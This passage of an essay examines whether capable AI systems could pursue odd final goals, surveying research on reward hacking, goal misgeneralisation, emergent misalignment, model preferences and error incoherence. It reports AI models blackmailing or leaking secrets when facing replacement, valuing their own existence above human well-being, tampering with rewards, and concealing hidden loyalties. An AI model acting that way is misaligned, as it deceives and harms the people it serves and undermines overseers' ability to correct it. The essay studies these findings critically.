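The strength of this evidence depends on whether the system really has the goal. Suppose a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of human writing to produce text, keeps steering conversations towards paperclips. The user may have told it to in the prompt, the instructions given to the model, in which case a new prompt would end the behaviour. Or training may have given it a habit of mentioning paperclips whatever the prompt. A habit involves no planning, so a filter that deleted the word "paperclip"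 would stop it. A model with paperclips as a final goal would look for a way round the filter and give up other things to find one. Nearly all the experiments so far concern prompts and habits.

### Game-playing agents from 2016 to 2022

The oldest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a spot where the targets kept reappearing and circled there. It never finished the race, but it scored more points than human players usually did.

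Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes several later cases. One agent, rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry, stopped watering the tomatoes and put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on end. In both cases the designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

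Sometimes the reward was right, but the agent learned to pursue something that had only accompanied it in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. One agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests, treating a means as an end. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) points out that this differs from other failures because the system stays competent instead of acting at random. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) argues that reward functions can contain the same confusion, because the people behind them mix what they want for its own sake with what they think will help them get it.

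Dung takes such cases as evidence that skill and reward vary independently, since training can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward. The one exception he mentions is that a system learns little from rewards that come too rarely. An agent rewarded only for a finished building would almost never complete one by trial and error, whether the building was a paperclip factory or a hospital.

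These agents are old, and each operated in only one small environment. The boat-racing agent, for example, could not act outside its game. Dung leaves open whether engineers could train the ability to solve a wide range of real problems through any reward at all. Language models can also learn to exploit loopholes, as the boat-racing agent did. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with a built-in flaw, such as a chance to tamper with the reward. Models often learned to exploit the flaw without being told to.

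### Goals that come from a prompt

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models have no goals of their own. A living thing must keep itself going or die, which gives it a drive that a river or a chatbot lacks. A model's goals come from whoever writes the prompt. If this is right, a model told to make paperclips is like the people in Yudkowsky's thought experiment whom aliens pay for paperclips. It can work hard at the task without caring about paperclips.

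A prompt can show whether skills that a system learned for other purposes will also serve a bad goal, though not whether a mind could value paperclips for their own sake. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models from several developers in imaginary companies and gave them ordinary business goals and access to email. When the company planned to replace a model, or changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal, some models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. The scenarios were artificial and left the models few other options, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real office. But blackmail takes some planning, and the models could do it without having a final goal of their own.

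### Whether odd preferences fit together

Some researchers think models do have values that nobody put in a prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving $5,000, receiving a ceramic mug and stopping an attempt to shut the model down. The researchers put each pair to a model 20 times, half of them in reverse order, and looked for utilities that would explain its choices. Their formula for the probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* was:

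P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, and the variance σ² measures how much that utility varies from one occasion to the next. Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model chooses *x* half the time. If the average for *x* is one unit higher and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

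The researchers then used the utilities to predict choices they had held back, and correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of those made by OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that chose at random. The utilities fitted better for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences became rarer in larger models, and in the largest they appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes checked.

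Some of these preferences were odd. When asked directly, models denied ranking one group's lives above another's, but their choices implied that they valued people from some countries more than others. Some models also valued their own existence above human well-being. The same utilities that explained the models' ordinary choices also contained these odd values. If the values came only from confusion, we would expect them to look like noise and to fade as models improved.

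Mazeika and colleagues also tried changing one small model's preferences. They trained it to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. In a separate test with open-ended questions, the share of answers in which it picked the highest-utility option fell only slightly, from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. This is close to giving the same planner a different goal, although it picked the highest-utility option only about a third of the time both before and after training.

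An agent with orderly preferences can still reverse them as time passes. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models discount delayed rewards along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to. In a simple version, an agent divides each reward by one plus the number of days it has to wait. It prefers 10 paperclips today to 15 tomorrow, because 15 ÷ 2 is only 7.5. Ten days earlier it would have preferred the 15, because 15 ÷ 12 is more than 10 ÷ 11. It would therefore make plans and then undo them, as Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays would when Tuesday began.

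In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue that Mazeika and colleagues overstated how coherent models are. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. One set ranged from slight contentment to the most intense happiness of someone's life. They then had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose an outcome at least as often when it improves. But when the alternative was saving an alligator from death, one model twice became less likely to choose a person's happiness as that happiness increased.

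Models passed this test 59.5 per cent of the time on average, according to the website for *Incoherent Values?*. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure, although a model that always saved the alligator would pass. Larger models were not always more coherent, as GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent of the time and its smaller version, GPT-5.4-Mini, passed 54.1 per cent. Letting them reason before answering raised these figures to 58.6 and 74.3 per cent.

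We couldn't tell from even perfect coherence whether a model's aims were good. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes training models to be coherent without telling them what to believe or want. Suppose a model thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 per cent chance of no rain. It should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for one worth £1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends £1.20 and gets back £1, whatever the weather. Developers could penalise a model for such certain losses without knowing whether it rained.

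Andrews warns that a model could pass every test of this kind even if its beliefs and aims were both terrible. If the method works, engineers could make a model that aims to make paperclips much harder to exploit without weakening that goal.

### When bad conduct spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. In conversations that had nothing to do with programming, the model then began telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans ran a similar experiment in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*. They trained a model to score as highly as possible in a repeated game against a partner who always cooperated. The model learned to betray the partner and also became more selfish in other tests.

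A fault in training can therefore spread, as assumed in the last of the four claims about agent A. But that claim shows that A is weak only if the fault spreads to what A can do, not just to how it behaves. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 altered versions. They then used 3,202 questions and tasks to test for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice.

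They left out questions on the subject of the training, because a model that has learned to give bad medical advice will naturally give more of it. For 12 of the 13 data sets, they also trained control versions on the same prompts with harmless answers, and the controls' behaviour hardly changed. They measured each kind of bad behaviour as a share of the room it had to grow:

Δ = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

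If a model used to deceive half the time and now deceives three-quarters of the time, Δ is 0.5. The researchers measured ability with tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They also recorded how often the models' answers made sense.

| Model | Average increase in bad behaviour (Δ) | Change in ability, in percentage points | Change in answers that made sense, in percentage points |
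|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Three of the models that clearly behaved worse also scored slightly higher on the ability tests than before. Ministral is the best evidence that worse behavior comes with lost ability, since its behavior worsened most and it also lost the most ability. Some of its apparent misconduct may have been incompetence, because a model that no longer knows the right answer can look as if it is lying. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability, and its behavior worsened far less.

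The last column gives less support to the idea that ability survives. Every model produced nonsense more often, which would make it worse at carrying out a conspiracy. Domingues and colleagues regard this as a side effect of the extra training, partly because Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence without behaving especially badly. The ability tests consist of short tasks, so they can't show whether an altered model could still carry out a plan that takes weeks.

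*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping training early usually prevented emergent misalignment while preserving more than 90 per cent of task performance. In those cases, the model learned most of the skill before it began to misbehave. The exception was training on reckless medical advice, where the bad conduct was itself the task.

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and the training brings out a villain it could already play. This would help explain why most of the models kept their abilities, since a change of character need not erase what they know. The misalignment would then be a trained habit of acting badly, and nobody has shown that these models would protect that habit or make plans to serve it. Such habits can still be hard to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues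 (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that the models don't admit to when asked directly.

### Understanding what people meant

Thorstad thinks the older game-playing agents are a poor guide to capable systems. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o answered no, gave sensible moral reasons, and also explained why an agent in the game with chests shouldn't just hoard keys. Thorstad expects systems to misunderstand their goals less often as they become more capable and learn from more of the world.

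He is probably right about understanding. But when Betley and colleagues trained the same model, GPT-4o, on insecure code, it argued for wiping out humanity. It seems unlikely that a few thousand pieces of bad code erased its knowledge of why people object to mass murder. Like the amoralist, a model can know what people want and do something else.

Thorstad also argues that an agent with an unwanted goal may not go to extremes to achieve it. He has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, a machine that valued green tea slightly too much would hardly take over the world for tea unless it cared extraordinarily little about everyone who stood in its way. This is a good reason to expect many AI systems with flawed goals to be harmless, but not a reason to think they would plan badly.

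### Errors that follow no plan

A machine might also fail too erratically to pursue any goal for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by dividing models' errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much its results scatter around their average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose three models try many times to hit a target at zero:

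| Results | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 or −3, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 or −1, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third model is much more accurate than the first, although its error-incoherence is as high as possible.

Hägele and colleagues gave several leading models of mid-2025 science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance between attempts. Among answers to the same question, the longer ones were also more erratic and about equally accurate, so the pattern wasn't just a result of harder questions taking longer. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, where they may even have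 been less consistent.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew, their aim at the right point improved faster than their reliability in reaching it. In a blog post about the work, the researchers imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the AI to pursue.

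Two online critiques dispute this. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper switches between its technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one, and *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion. The first criticism is fair. A thief who tries a different way into the bank every night, and fails differently each time, would get erratic results while pursuing the same goal throughout.

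The findings give some reason to doubt that AI systems like those of 2025 could carry out a long and difficult plan. But the models in these experiments had the sensible goals of answering questions correctly and writing working programs. Whatever makes an AI system unreliable over a long task should therefore affect one that builds hospitals as well as one that makes paperclips.

Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to a question reduces the variance, and averaging 32 answers cuts it to about one thirty-second. This is harder to do with actions, since an agent often can't repeat an action and keep the average result. They also accept that if developers train models towards a badly chosen target, bias could come to dominate the error as models improve, and the models would then do the wrong thing more and more reliably, like the boat.

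### Relevance and competition

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives another reason why separating intelligence from values might make a machine stupid. Any real-world choice involves far more facts than anyone could consider, so a planner has to know which ones matter. This is called the frame problem. Even 50 true-or-false facts have more than a million billion possible combinations. Animals cope because evolution has given them values that narrow the search. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it finds out whether the berry is poisonous. According to the paper, language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, which helps them focus on what is relevant.

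This may well explain how language models became so capable, but it doesn't show that a model needs good values to know what is relevant to a bad goal. Someone who hates football can still learn what matters in a match. Most of the altered models in Domingues and colleagues' experiment also kept their scores on ability tests when their conduct got worse, though they had presumably retained some of what they had absorbed about human values. And if it is impossible to calculate the best way to make paperclips, the same is true of a good goal such as providing hospital beds.

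Competition could make strange goals rare even if they barely reduced an agent's intelligence. Suppose two machines reinvest what they earn. One grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on paperclips and grows by 9.9 per cent. After 100 years, the first machine will be about 10 per cent larger than the second, and after 1,000 years about two and a half times as large. But a machine that put off making paperclips until it had beaten its rivals would grow as fast as they did. Spending the same amount on a more ordinary goal, such as providing hospital beds, would also slow a machine's growth.

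Training is a kind of competition too, because it strengthens whatever produces good results. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could favour systems that want a high reward, or want their developers to keep using them, since these goals are simple and lead to success in many tasks. Anyone who thinks it irrational to make paperclips for their own sake will probably say the same about collecting reward for its own sake. If this argument is right, training would produce capable systems with irrational goals because those goals help them succeed.
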